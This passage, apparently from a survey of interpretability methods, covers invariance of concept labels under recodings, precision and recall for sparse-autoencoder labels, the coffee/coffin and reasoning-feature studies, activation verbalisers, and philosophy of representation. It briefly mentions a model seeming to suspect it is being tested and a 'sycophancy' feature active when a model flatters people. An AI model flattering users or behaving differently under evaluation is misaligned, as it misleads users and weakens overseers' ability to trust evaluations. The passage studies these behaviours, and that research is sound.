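One half of the proof is straightforward. If T has this form, we can find a block's coordinates in their new positions, undo the block's recoding, and apply the old label map. For the other half, Zaghw and colleagues consider the abstraction whose labels record the complete value of every block. If T preserves this abstraction, we can recover each original block in full from its own group of new coordinates, so T must have recoded the blocks separately.

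In the clock example, rotating the two axes within their block changes both coordinates of every hour. We can still set the time to three o'clock by setting both coordinates to their new values, but setting only the first coordinate to 0 may now mean something different.

Zaghw and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong with two variables, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1 and each a block of its own. The high-level variables are simply Z₁ = x₁ and Z₂ = x₂. The recoding is

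T(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₂),

where ⊕, or XOR, gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. T is its own inverse, so no information is lost. Suppose we want to hold x₁ at 0:

| x₁, x₂ | y₁, y₂ | y₁, y₂ after setting x₁ to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the last column, y₁ always equals y₂. The intervention set a variable to a constant in the original coordinates, but in the new ones it copies the current value of y₂ into y₁. The labels Z₁ = y₁ ⊕ y₂ and Z₂ = y₂ now both depend on y₂, so we cannot read them from separate blocks.

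Absorption has the same form if we treat features as either on or off. Let x₁ be "starts with L" and x₂ be "is the word 'lion'". In ordinary text, neither feature is on, only x₁ is on, or both are on. For these three combinations, T gives the absorbed dictionary, in which y₁ is off for "lion" and on for other words that start with L. The label "starts with L" no longer corresponds to one coordinate, but a researcher could put both coordinates in a single block. T would then recode values within that block, which the theorem allows.

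However, the theorem then covers only interventions on the whole block, so it doesn't guarantee anything about changing the first letter separately from the word. Larger blocks allow more recodings but fewer separate interventions. If a whole layer forms one block, any invertible recoding is allowed, and the explanation depends almost entirely on the label map.

A recoding that mixes blocks can still preserve a particular abstraction. Zaghw and colleagues take four binary variables in two blocks, (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄), with Z₁ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and Z₂ = x₃ ⊕ x₄. They replace x₁ with x₁ ⊕ x₃ and x₂ with x₂ ⊕ x₃, and keep the second block unchanged. The first block now depends on x₃, but Z₁ can still be recovered by XORing its two new coordinates, because (x₁ ⊕ x₃) ⊕ (x₂ ⊕ x₃) = x₁ ⊕ x₂. The theorem therefore does not rule out a researcher's description just because two representations mix its blocks,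 and the researcher has to check that description separately.

Zaghw and colleagues also tried transferring interventions between autoencoders trained separately on artificial data. Four of the ten additional autoencoders reconstructed the data well enough to use. When they edited a whole block in a reference autoencoder and translated the edit into these four, the outputs differed from the intended results by at most about 1.2% of the variance in the data.

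The data and the autoencoders had the same two-block structure, and the researchers fitted the label maps using examples with known concept values. For a language model, someone would first have to find the blocks. Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that SAEs from different seeds may differ partly by recodings within shared subspaces, but those subspaces are not yet blocks that correspond to particular concepts. The theorem does not cover feature splitting, because T must be an invertible recoding within one space and feature splitting occurs between dictionaries of different sizes.

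## Write the labels and measure how well they fit

Once an SAE is trained, someone has to write a label for each dictionary element they want to use, then test it on inputs that played no part in writing it. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on a large body of text and record how strongly the element activates on each passage.
2. Ask a person or a language model to describe what some of the activating passages have in common. This description is the label.
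3. Ask another person or model to predict, from the label alone, how strongly the element will activate on new passages.
4. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) quotes a version of this by Cunningham and colleagues, in which a language model both writes the labels and predicts the activations. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Automation is hard to avoid because one layer of a large model can yield millions of elements.

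### A worked example

A correlation does not show what kind of mistake a label makes. The kind of mistake is easier to see if we ask only whether the element is active. Suppose a labeller read the ten passages that activated an element most strongly, saw that a train was late in every one, and wrote "late trains". In a later test, the element is active on 100 of 1,000 passages.

| | Element active | Element inactive |
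|---|---|---|
| Passage fits "late trains" | 19 | 1 |
| Passage does not fit | 81 | 899 |

Precision is the share of label-fitting passages that activate the element, here 19 out of 20, or 95%. Recall is the share of activating passages that fit the label, here 19 out of 100, or 19%. The other 81 activating passages are about cancelled flights, missed ferries and buses that never came. They activate the element less strongly, and the labeller never saw any like them.

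If the labeller had instead sampled passages from the whole range of activations, they might have written "disrupted journeys":

| | Element active | Element inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Passage fits "disrupted journeys" | 88 | 22 |
| Passage does not fit | 12 | 878 |

Precision falls to 80%, but recall rises to 88%. Overall accuracy would have hidden most of this difference. "Late trains" gives the right prediction on 91.8% of passages, but always predicting "inactive" would be right on 90% of them.

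Recall is often the more important figure for explaining a network. A researcher who sees the element activate and concludes "the network has recognised a late train" would be wrong 81 times out of 100. Precision supports the opposite inference, from a late train in the text to activity in the element. The two figures swap if we treat the element as the detector and the label as the truth, so readers need to know which convention a paper follows.

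Precision also depends on how common activation is in the test set. Suppose the element activates on only one in a thousand ordinary passages, so the tester added extra activating passages to have enough to study. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, the label "disrupted journeys" would fit 88 of the 100 that activate the element. At the same error rate as before, it would also fit about 2,440 that do not, so its precision would be about 3.5%.

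### What turns a pattern on and what it does to the output

These scores test input-side labels, which describe what activates a pattern. An output-side label describes how the pattern affects the network's output. The element in the example might activate on disrupted journeys and make an apology more likely. "Disrupted journeys" would then be a correct input-side label, and "about to apologise" a correct output-side label.

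Researchers often look for output-side labels by steering, which means strengthening or weakening an element while the network runs. Ronge and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a public language model. They used existing SAEs with 32,768 elements for each of the model's 32 layers, and labels written by another language model, o4-mini.

One element in layer 18 had the label "mentions of coffee and related terms". It activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and it activated more strongly on test sentences more closely related to coffee. The model normally continued "My favorite drink is" by writing about margaritas and mojitos, but strengthening the element made it write about coffee. The label therefore fit both the text that activated the element and the element's effect on the model's output.

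Other labels did not reliably predict what strengthening the element would do. When Ronge and colleagues strengthened an element labelled "mentions of tennis and related terms", the sport the model named as its favourite changed from baseball to soccer, and it changed to tennis only when they doubled the steering strength. An element labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" activated on "Racing Pigeon", but strengthening it changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin. This second case is less clear, since a robin is arguably an airborne topic.

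Ronge and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so the examples show that input-side and output-side labels can disagree, but not how often. They also cite a broader result from Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, who deleted features to measure how much each one contributed to an output. A feature's activity predicted its contribution much less accurately than an estimate of its effect on the output did.

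The variables in a high-level description have to take the right values on each input and then have the right effects, so researchers need to know both what a feature represents and what manipulating it does. Ronge and colleagues conclude that researchers should pay less attention to the first and more to the second, which makes sense if the goal is to control a model.

### Coffee and coffins

The study takes its title from an element in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee". The element activated on the token "coff", so it responded to "coffin" as well as "coffee". Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model's continuation normally mentioned a coffin, but when they weakened the element, it used other words such as "casket" instead. The label "the letters coff" fits both the element's responses and its effects better than "references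 to coffee".

An ordinary scoring test could easily miss this. If "coffee" is 49 times as common as "coffin" in the test passages, and the element activates on both, the label "coffee" has a recall of 98%. To expose the mistake, someone has to think of checking "coffin" and add more passages that contain it.

Ronge and colleagues found similar failures in layer 18, not only in layer 29, where we might expect patterns tied to particular strings of letters because it is close to the output. An element whose label concerned the word "Morocco" also activated on "morsel" and "morals", and one labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" activated on a photographer's exposure settings.

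Another layer 18 element had the label "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". It activated after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison, but not on the word "coffee" alone. The label is roughly right about drinks in general, but its emphasis on wine and coffee is wrong.

Labels can also fail to distinguish similar elements. Five elements in layer 18 had labels about coffee, so Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to suit each label and measured how all five elements responded. The element with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five lists. A label can score well against unrelated text and still not help to tell similar elements apart, so the test set should include near misses as well as random passages.

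Other mistakes become obvious when someone looks beyond the strongest activations. For example, an element labelled as referring to climate change was active on almost 97% of all tokens.

Ronge and colleagues argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people intend to rely on these methods for safety. This is a fair warning against using labels unchecked, but their examples don't show what proportion of labels are wrong, and some of the faults may be in o4-mini's descriptions rather than in the elements. "The letters coff" is a clear label, although not the human concept researchers hoped to find.

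### Reasoning features and the word "wait"

A label such as "reasoning" is harder to check because written reasoning also has a recognisable style. Worked solutions often contain words like "wait", "but" and "let". An element more active on these solutions than on other text could be responding to the reasoning or just to the words.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two across 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each combination, they compared every element's highest activation on reasoning passages with its highest on general web text. They ranked the elements by Cohen's d (the difference between the two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation) and kept the top 100 as candidates.

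They then found the words that most strongly activated each candidate and inserted a few of them into web text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates became significantly more active. This range includes effects as small as d = 0.2 and uses the largest effect from several ways of inserting the words, which tends to raise the percentages. In the 14 combinations detailed in the main paper, between 23% and 66% of candidates showed a large effect (d ≥ 0.8).

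Ma and colleagues used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples among the candidates that inserted words did not activate. The model proposed what an element might be detecting, then wrote texts that contained the proposed pattern but no reasoning. A text counted as a false positive if the element's activation exceeded half its highest value on the original reasoning passages. The model also paraphrased reasoning passages without changing their logic, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if activation fell below 5% of that highest value. The search ended after ten rounds, or earlier if it had found three false positives and three false negatives.

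Ma and colleagues tested 248 elements in this way, and Gemini classified none of them as a genuine reasoning feature. It classified 236 with high confidence as responding to something else. Many responded to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to formal openings such as "The problem asks".

Ma and colleagues also suggest why SAEs might favour such phrases. Suppose each reasoning passage produces an activation vector with two parts, each of length 1. One part is a fixed direction for a word like "wait". The other is the reasoning, which varies between passages. In one passage, it is spread evenly over 100 other directions, with a strength of 0.1 in each. If the dictionary contains all 101 directions at right angles, minimising the squared error plus λ times total activity reduces every strength by λ/2, or to zero if it is smaller than that. With λ = 0.4, the word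 keeps a strength of 0.8 and all 100 reasoning directions disappear. More generally, they prove that the expected part of the reasoning that survives shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. They present this as a simplified model that motivates their experiments, and it does not show that real networks represent reasoning in this way.

The result of zero out of 248 is less damning than it sounds, because a determined search can find exceptions to most labels. "Disrupted journeys" had 22 false positives and 12 false negatives in the worked example, so it might well fail the same kind of test despite being a useful label. Counterexamples show that a label has exceptions, but we need precision and recall on a stated set of inputs to know how common they are. The first test is also open to question, because the word "wait" is evidence of reasoning, and a network that tracked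 reasoning might respond to it.

Even so, the study gives good reason to reject "reasoning" as a label when the only evidence is a difference in activation between two kinds of text. It doesn't show that the models lack representations of reasoning. Ma and colleagues note that such representations could be spread over many elements, and they studied only single elements picked out by this comparison.

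### Having a model put activations into words

A dictionary limits a researcher to labelling the elements it contains. Two methods from 2026 produce words directly from whole activation vectors.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the language model under study. The first copy turns an activation vector into a written description. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and adjusts the second to reconstruct more accurately. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

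FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

The score is 0 if the second copy does no better than always guessing the average vector, and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. Initial training on summaries of text written by another model gave the pair a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high FVE shows that the description contains information about the vector, but not that its words have their ordinary meaning. The two copies could score well with a private code in which "rabbit" stands for something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the initial practice and a penalty during training were enough to keep the descriptions readable, but a readable description may still be false. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. They found that such descriptions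 usually had the right theme, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens.

They therefore checked descriptions in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. In another test, the model was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activation vectors and steered the model with the difference between them. The steering worked about half the time.

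Some descriptions cannot be checked against independent facts. For example, the method sometimes describes a model as suspecting that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions were more common on real tests than in ordinary use, and became less common when they made the tests more realistic. This supports the label, but descriptions triggered by the tests' artificial style would show the same pattern.

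In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published a method that needs no second model. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change to the activations at one layer would change the activations at the last layer, at the same token and all later ones. It averages these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. For a new activation vector h, the lens computes

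scores = softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into scores for words, and norm rescales the vector. The highest-scoring words are those that h tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts. They are output-side labels by construction.

This makes some agreement with the output inevitable, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. Tests on words that the model does not output are more informative. In one such test, the researchers asked models to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones, although neither word appeared in the text.

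They also tested whether the labelled directions affected a model's answers. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

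A further experiment, by Gurnee and colleagues, suggests how far input-side and output-side evidence can diverge. They recorded the activations that distinguished a request to talk about one concept from requests about 100 others, then split each resulting vector into a part built from 16 of the lens's word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder rescaled to the same size. Most of the activation pattern that identified the concept therefore had little effect on whether the model named it.

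One reason to be careful with FVE is that a description could account for 80% of the variance and still leave out the small part that affects the model's output.

A word from the lens may also apply to only some of the model's behaviour. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) discuss an experiment with a Spanish passage. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model answered that the passage was in French but continued it in Spanish. The label "the language of the text" fits the direction's role in answering questions, but something else must carry the language when the model continues the passage.

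In the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping words had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. Tests involving several languages and misspelled words succeeded, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed. He thinks the failures may be due to experimental error or to Qwen being a weaker model. He expects the lens to produce many false positives and considers it more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. It also works mainly with single tokens, and a token such as "reward" can be ambiguous.

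### How good a score a label needs

The score a label needs depends on the explanation that will use it. Suppose an explanation relies on five labels, each correct 90% of the time when its pattern is active. If the errors are independent, all five are correct only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). For the whole set to be correct 90% of the time, each label would need to be correct about 98% of the time. Each label could be less accurate if the errors tended to occur together, but a researcher would have to measure whether they do.

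A label should also beat simpler alternatives on the same test. "References to coffee" should predict activations better than "the letters coff", and "reasoning" should do better than a list of words such as "wait" and "let". Heap and colleagues found that labels can score nearly as well on a random network as on a trained one, so the score on a random network is another useful baseline. These comparisons matter more than whether a correlation passes a fixed threshold, because an easy test set can give a wrong label a high score.

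Even a high input-side score cannot show that the network uses the pattern, or which of two labels is right when both fit exactly the same inputs. For example, if a network only read recipes, "coffee" and "the letters coff" might match the same passages, and testing more recipes would not separate their scores.

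## Ask what makes a label true of a pattern

Philosophers have long studied what makes a state inside a system stand for one thing rather than another, and the choice between "coffee" and "the letters coff" is one case of this problem. They reserve the word "representation" for states whose content (what the state stands for) helps explain what the system does, whereas machine learning researchers often use it for any activation between input and output.

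The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three widely accepted conditions on representation and turns each into an experiment. She regards them as building blocks for a theory and not as a strict definition:

1. Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
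3. Misrepresentation: the pattern can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Geiger, Harding and Icard apply these conditions to B2, the variable in the equality algorithm that is 1 when the second pair matches.

### Information

For Harding, a pattern is the whole set of activation vectors that one part of a network produces across the inputs in a task. A single vector carries no information by itself, just as a single flash from a signal lamp means nothing to a sailor who doesn't know the code. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is

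I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z in bits before anyone looks at the activations, and H(Z | h) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If there are three shapes and all 81 inputs are equally likely, the second pair matches a third of the time, so H(Z) is about 0.92 bits. B2 always gives the right answer, so it carries all 0.92 bits.

In a real network we don't know H(Z | h), but a probe's expected loss (its cross-entropy, in bits) gives an upper limit on it. If a probe has an average loss of 0.2 bits on new inputs, the activations carry at least about 0.72 bits of information about whether the second pair matches.

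This condition requires only a correlation that holds on new inputs, and a pattern usually correlates with many things. B2 also carries some information about the final answer, since "yes" is correct on a third of the inputs where the second pair matches and on two thirds of those where it doesn't. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the ink available where it was printed.

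### Use

People use the map's information about streets to find their way, but they don't use its information about ink. To test whether a network uses the information in a pattern, Harding proposes removing that information and checking whether performance gets worse. If we set B2 in the equality algorithm by tossing a coin, the answer would be right half the time.

However, scrambling B1 would have exactly the same effect, and a network may encode both variables in the same activation vector. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give roughly the same readings before and after the intervention. If we remove the information about the second pair, a probe should still detect whether the first pair matches.

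The damage should also be of the expected kind. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% as the next word after "the man with the children". If we remove the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, the two probabilities should move towards 50%. A switch to "was" might lower the model's score, but it would not be evidence that the model had been using the information about number.

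Experiments can only approximate these requirements. We don't know how later layers read the information, so the intervention has to remove it for every plausible way of reading it, but we can train only a limited number of probes. We also can't check every other property. Iterative null-space projection repeatedly removes the directions a linear probe could use to read a property. Harding, cited by Williams and colleagues, argues that this method cannot distinguish the proposed property from others that might explain the result.

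### Misrepresentation

According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the philosopher Fred Dretske understood information as factive, so a state can carry the information that two shapes match only if they do match. If representing were just carrying information in this sense, a network could never represent two shapes as matching when they didn't. Mutual information is an average, so it allows exceptions, but it gives us no reason to call them errors.

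In the equality algorithm, suppose the second pair is two smiling faces and someone holds B2 at 0. B2 is now wrong, and the answer will be too if B1 is right. To look for a similar error in a network, Harding would start with an input on which the network fails, then change the activations so that probes read the property's true value while their readings of other properties stay roughly the same. If the output improves in the expected way, the original activations misrepresented the property.

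Harding imagines a model that judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. If the model does so because it represents "waltzes" as a verb, as it might, then changing the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a real intervention on a model's encoding of singular and plural that improved its accuracy. It treats improvements after such corrections as evidence of misrepresentation.

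The test can miss errors that cancel out. If B1 and B2 are both wrong, the final answer is still right. To find the double error, we would have to notice that correcting either variable alone makes the answer wrong but correcting both does not.

Yetman rejects the third condition. Someone with an accurate map will keep getting lost if they hold it upside down, and a driver who stays on highways can rely on a map that is accurate only about highways. Success and failure therefore depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on its accuracy. This is a good reason not to infer misrepresentation from failure alone, but it does not show that a state could represent something without being able to misrepresent it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) treats the possibility of error more as a requirement that any theory of content should meet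 than as something that determines content.

Yetman also objects that Harding's conditions apply to one task at a time. Having a map of Toronto explains how someone can travel between any two points in the city, not just how they made one journey. But if we say only that a pattern represents sameness in a task with shapes, we have no basis for predicting what the network will do with arrows.

### What determines the content

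Sometimes several properties meet the first two conditions equally well. Suppose that in the training data for the equality task, objects of the same shape always had the same colour, and objects of different shapes always had different colours. The task was to compare shapes, but the pattern that plays the role of B2 in the trained network depends only on colour. If we now give the network a red triangle and a blue triangle as its second pair, the pattern goes into its "different" state. We could label the pattern "same shape" and call this a mistake, or label it "same colour" and call it correct.

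Ned Block and others have defended conceptual-role accounts, which hold that a state's content depends on its causes and effects within a larger system. Geiger, Harding and Icard use a similar idea. Once the inputs and output have meanings, B2 means "the second pair matches" because of its place in the algorithm, and the part of a network that plays the same role inherits that meaning. For the coloured triangles, this approach favours the label "same colour", because colour determines which state the pattern is in.

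A pattern's role inside the network may not be enough to connect it to anything in the outside world. Harding notes that a conceptual-role account must either add a separate theory of reference or include causes and effects outside the network. For a language model, this affects whether a pattern labelled "coffee" can be about the drink or only about the word.

Dretske, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea appeal instead to biological or learned function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails. Likewise, a state may have the function of tracking something because evolution or learning preserved it for that purpose. Shea argues that representations have exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and take part in internal algorithms that serve a task or function.

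Functions give us a standard for error, but we still have to decide what a pattern's function is. Training preserved the colour-sensitive pattern because it led to correct answers about shape, which supports labelling it "same shape" and counting its response as an error. But the pattern responds to colour exactly as it did during training, and only the inputs have changed. According to Harding, philosophers who follow Neander would usually deny that a case like this is misrepresentation. Either way, we need to know about the training data as well as the trained network. Deciding the function is harder for language models, which are trained in several stages with different objectives. Harding says it is also unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt should count as a process that gives patterns their functions.

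William Ramsey demands a reason for calling a state a representation. Yetman quotes his complaint that philosophers are starting to count anything "causally relevant to the processing" as a representation. If B2 were just a relay that closed when two wires had the same voltage, the label "same" might add nothing to the wiring diagram. According to Artiga (2024), philosophers use the concept of structural representation to identify processes that are hard to explain without representations. A structural representation is one whose parts are related to one another as the things they stand for are, like the parts of a map.

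One possible example is a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. Yetman reports that they retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the game tree, and 99.98% of its moves were still legal in test games drawn from the full tree. A stored table of familiar games and replies would not explain this. Chalmers reports that probes could read the state of each square from the network's activations. When researchers changed the activations for a square from "black tile" to "white tile", the network chose moves better suited to the altered board. The label "black tile" therefore helps explain how the network deals with unfamiliar positions.

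In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Frances Egan gives content a smaller role. She argues that causal facts explain a device's behaviour and determine which computation it performs. These facts may support a description in terms of content, which she calls a "gloss", but the gloss does not explain the behaviour. On this view, "same colour" might be the better label for predicting the network's answers and "same shape" for describing what its training was meant to achieve. Neither has to be the one true label, but the causal facts would have to support whichever label we chose.

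Chalmers observes that many theories of content rely on information, use or both. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, while use often leaves several contents possible. Theories therefore increasingly combine the two.

### Swapping 0 and 1

Knowing exactly how a device works may still leave us with two descriptions of it. In *Content, computation and externalism*, the philosopher Oron Shagrir describes an electronic gate that emits more than 5 volts if both its inputs are above 5 volts, and a lower voltage otherwise. We can label the voltages in two ways:

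| Input voltages | Output voltage | Low = 0, high = 1 | Low = 1, high = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| High, low | Low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

With the first set of labels, this is an AND gate, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. With the second, the same gate is an OR gate, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1. Of the 16 possible rules for two binary inputs and one output, 12 become a different rule when we swap the labels. The other four, which copy or reverse one of the inputs, stay the same.

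The rule for B1, B2 and C in the equality algorithm is XNOR, which gives 1 when its inputs are the same. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout turns it into XOR, which gives 1 when its inputs differ. The network then gets every answer wrong if an output of 1 still means "yes", but every answer right if 0 means "yes".

Shagrir and Mark Sprevak argue that we need to know what a system's states mean to say which computation it performs. In *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2020), Shagrir bases the main argument for this view on systems that implement several automata at once, using the same physical properties. Egan replies that the relevant external facts are causal facts about how voltages affect the device, not facts about what represents what. Joe Dewhurst, whose work is discussed in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet* (2019), also rejects using meaning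 to decide what a system computes.

The choice between AND and OR matters less once we know what the voltages stand for. Suppose the gate controls a lift with two doors. A high input means a door is shut, and a high output starts the lift. We can describe this as an AND gate ("the lift moves if both doors are shut, and otherwise stays still") or as an OR gate ("the lift stays still if either door is open, and otherwise moves"). Both descriptions mean the same thing, so which voltage we call 1 is only a matter of notation.

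Fixing the meanings of the inputs and output also largely settles the inner labels in the equality task. B2 is in one state when the second pair matches and in the other when it doesn't, so anyone who swapped the labels "match" and "mismatch" would be wrong on every input. But if they swapped the labels for both B1 and B2, they couldn't discover the mistake from the output alone, because the rule "answer yes if B1 and B2 agree" would still be true under any intervention on B1 or B2. They would have to check the labels against the inputs.

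Fixing the inputs and outputs still does not determine what a system computes. Shagrir points out in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that we can also group the system's physical states in different ways. Suppose a gate has three voltage levels, and its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If low counts as 0 and high as 1, it is an AND gate when we count medium as 0 and an OR gate when we count medium as 1.

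The same thing could happen with activations. Suppose a node's value is 0 for two different shapes, 0.5 for the same shape in different colours, and 1 for the same shape in the same colour. The right label is "same shape and colour" if we count only 1 as active, but "same shape" if we also count 0.5. We would have to find out whether 0.5 affects later layers more like 0 or more like 1.

Properties that always occur together are harder to choose between. For example, when every object is 0 or 1, "the pair matches" and "the number of 1s is even" are true of the same pairs. No choice of input and output meanings will separate them unless we extend the task to include other objects.

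The relations between states can also fail to determine their labels. Yetman describes a study in which Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples of colour codes paired with colour names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The correct name was among the model's three most likely answers 34% of the time. When they paired the codes with different names in a way that preserved the relations between colours, the figure was 36%, and when they paired codes and names at random, it was 13%. The model could use the structure of the colour space with either set of labels, so which code went with "orange" depended on the examples and not on the structure alone.

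Finally, content may depend on the environment. Chalmers cites Hilary Putnam's imaginary planet, where the liquid that people call "water" looks and behaves like ours but has a different chemical composition. Putnam argued that their word refers to their liquid and ours to H₂O. Two networks with identical activations, one on each planet, might then represent different liquids. Chalmers suggests that for most purposes we can use a label such as "the clear liquid around here", which fits both networks.

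### Errors and exact descriptions

Suppose a network for the three-shape task makes only one kind of mistake. When the second pair is a pentagon followed by a square, the pattern for B2 goes into its "match" state. The network then gives the wrong answer on 9 of the 81 inputs, one for each possible first pair. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresents this pair as a match.

But we could replace B2 with a variable B2* that is 1 if the two objects match or if they are a pentagon followed by a square. The algorithm with B2* predicts all 81 answers, so under this description the network makes no errors. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that, on their account, a network like this strictly implements the algorithm with B2* and not the one with B2. If we adjusted the description like this after every wrong answer, we could never say that the network had misrepresented anything.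 So to call something an error, we have to prefer a description that fits the network less exactly.

Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest some reasons for doing this. The simpler algorithm may better predict what the network will do on new inputs. Or the network may be part of a larger system that tends to correct its wrong answers, in which case the equality algorithm describes the behaviour those corrections move the network towards.

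We can test some of these reasons by redrawing the pentagons and squares in different sizes and styles. If the false matches disappear, the network had trouble with particular drawings, and B2 with occasional errors is the better description. If the false matches continue however we draw the shapes, B2* better describes what the pattern responds to. We might still call the false matches errors, but only by a standard outside the pattern, such as the answers that training rewarded.

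Without such a standard, we could defend any label by calling its exceptions errors. In the earlier example, "late trains" fitted only 19 of the 100 passages that activated an element, but we could claim that the element misrepresented the other 81.

Harding's correction test partly guards against this. If the "coffee" element had been misrepresenting a coffin as coffee, weakening it should have improved the model's text about the funeral, but "casket" was no more accurate than "coffin". But the experiment did not check whether weakening the element also changed other information.

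### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Many SAE labels name concepts, such as "coffee" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". Chalmers argues that we also need to identify propositions, which can be true or false, and a system's attitudes towards them, such as belief and desire. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". We need to know the attitude too, because believing that a war has started is very different from having a war as a goal.

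Some features may not correspond to concepts. Chalmers discusses a "sycophancy" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters people. A person can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even having the concept, and the same may be true of the model.

B2 = 1 already expresses the proposition that the second pair matches, because the algorithm fixes which objects B2 is about. In ordinary text, a network has to keep track of which concepts go together. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues on a model given text about people and the countries they lived in. They used separate probes to identify the names and countries, then a third to determine which name went with which country. They could then recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers considers this a promising step, but the method works only for a limited set of propositions.

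Researchers have also tried to edit propositions. Chalmers describes an experiment that changed a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model's output included advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit had not given it a consistent representation of the new "fact".

To identify an attitude, we have to look at the role the proposition plays. Chalmers suggests that even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. He calls such states generalised propositional attitudes, so that we can discuss them without deciding whether the system has a mind. A network might use a pattern labelled "the second pair matches" to describe its input, while a robot might use a pattern with the same label to represent its goal. If the shapes do not match,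 the network should change the pattern, but the robot should move the shapes.

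## Work out whether labels and update rules yield higher-level rules

An explanation needs rules as well as labels. As the lamp network showed, a label can be true on every input and still give us no rule for the output. A short test shows whether a set of labels has this problem.

### The same-label condition

Let F be the network's update from one stage to a later one, which may be the next layer or several layers on. It takes a state s, meaning a list of activations, to the state F(s). The label map τ gives each state its label. We want a higher-level rule G that works on labels alone:

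G(τ(s)) = τ(F(s)) for every state s.

Labelling a state and then applying G should give the same result as running the network and then labelling the state it reaches.

Such a rule exists exactly when any two states with the same label lead to states with the same next label:

if τ(s) = τ(t), then τ(F(s)) = τ(F(t)).

To prove this, first suppose that G exists and that s and t have the same label. Then τ(F(s)) = G(τ(s)) = G(τ(t)) = τ(F(t)), so their next labels are also the same. Conversely, suppose the condition holds. For each label, let G give the label of F(s), where s is any state with that label. The choice of s doesn't matter, because all states with the same label have the same next label, so G gives the correct next label for every state.

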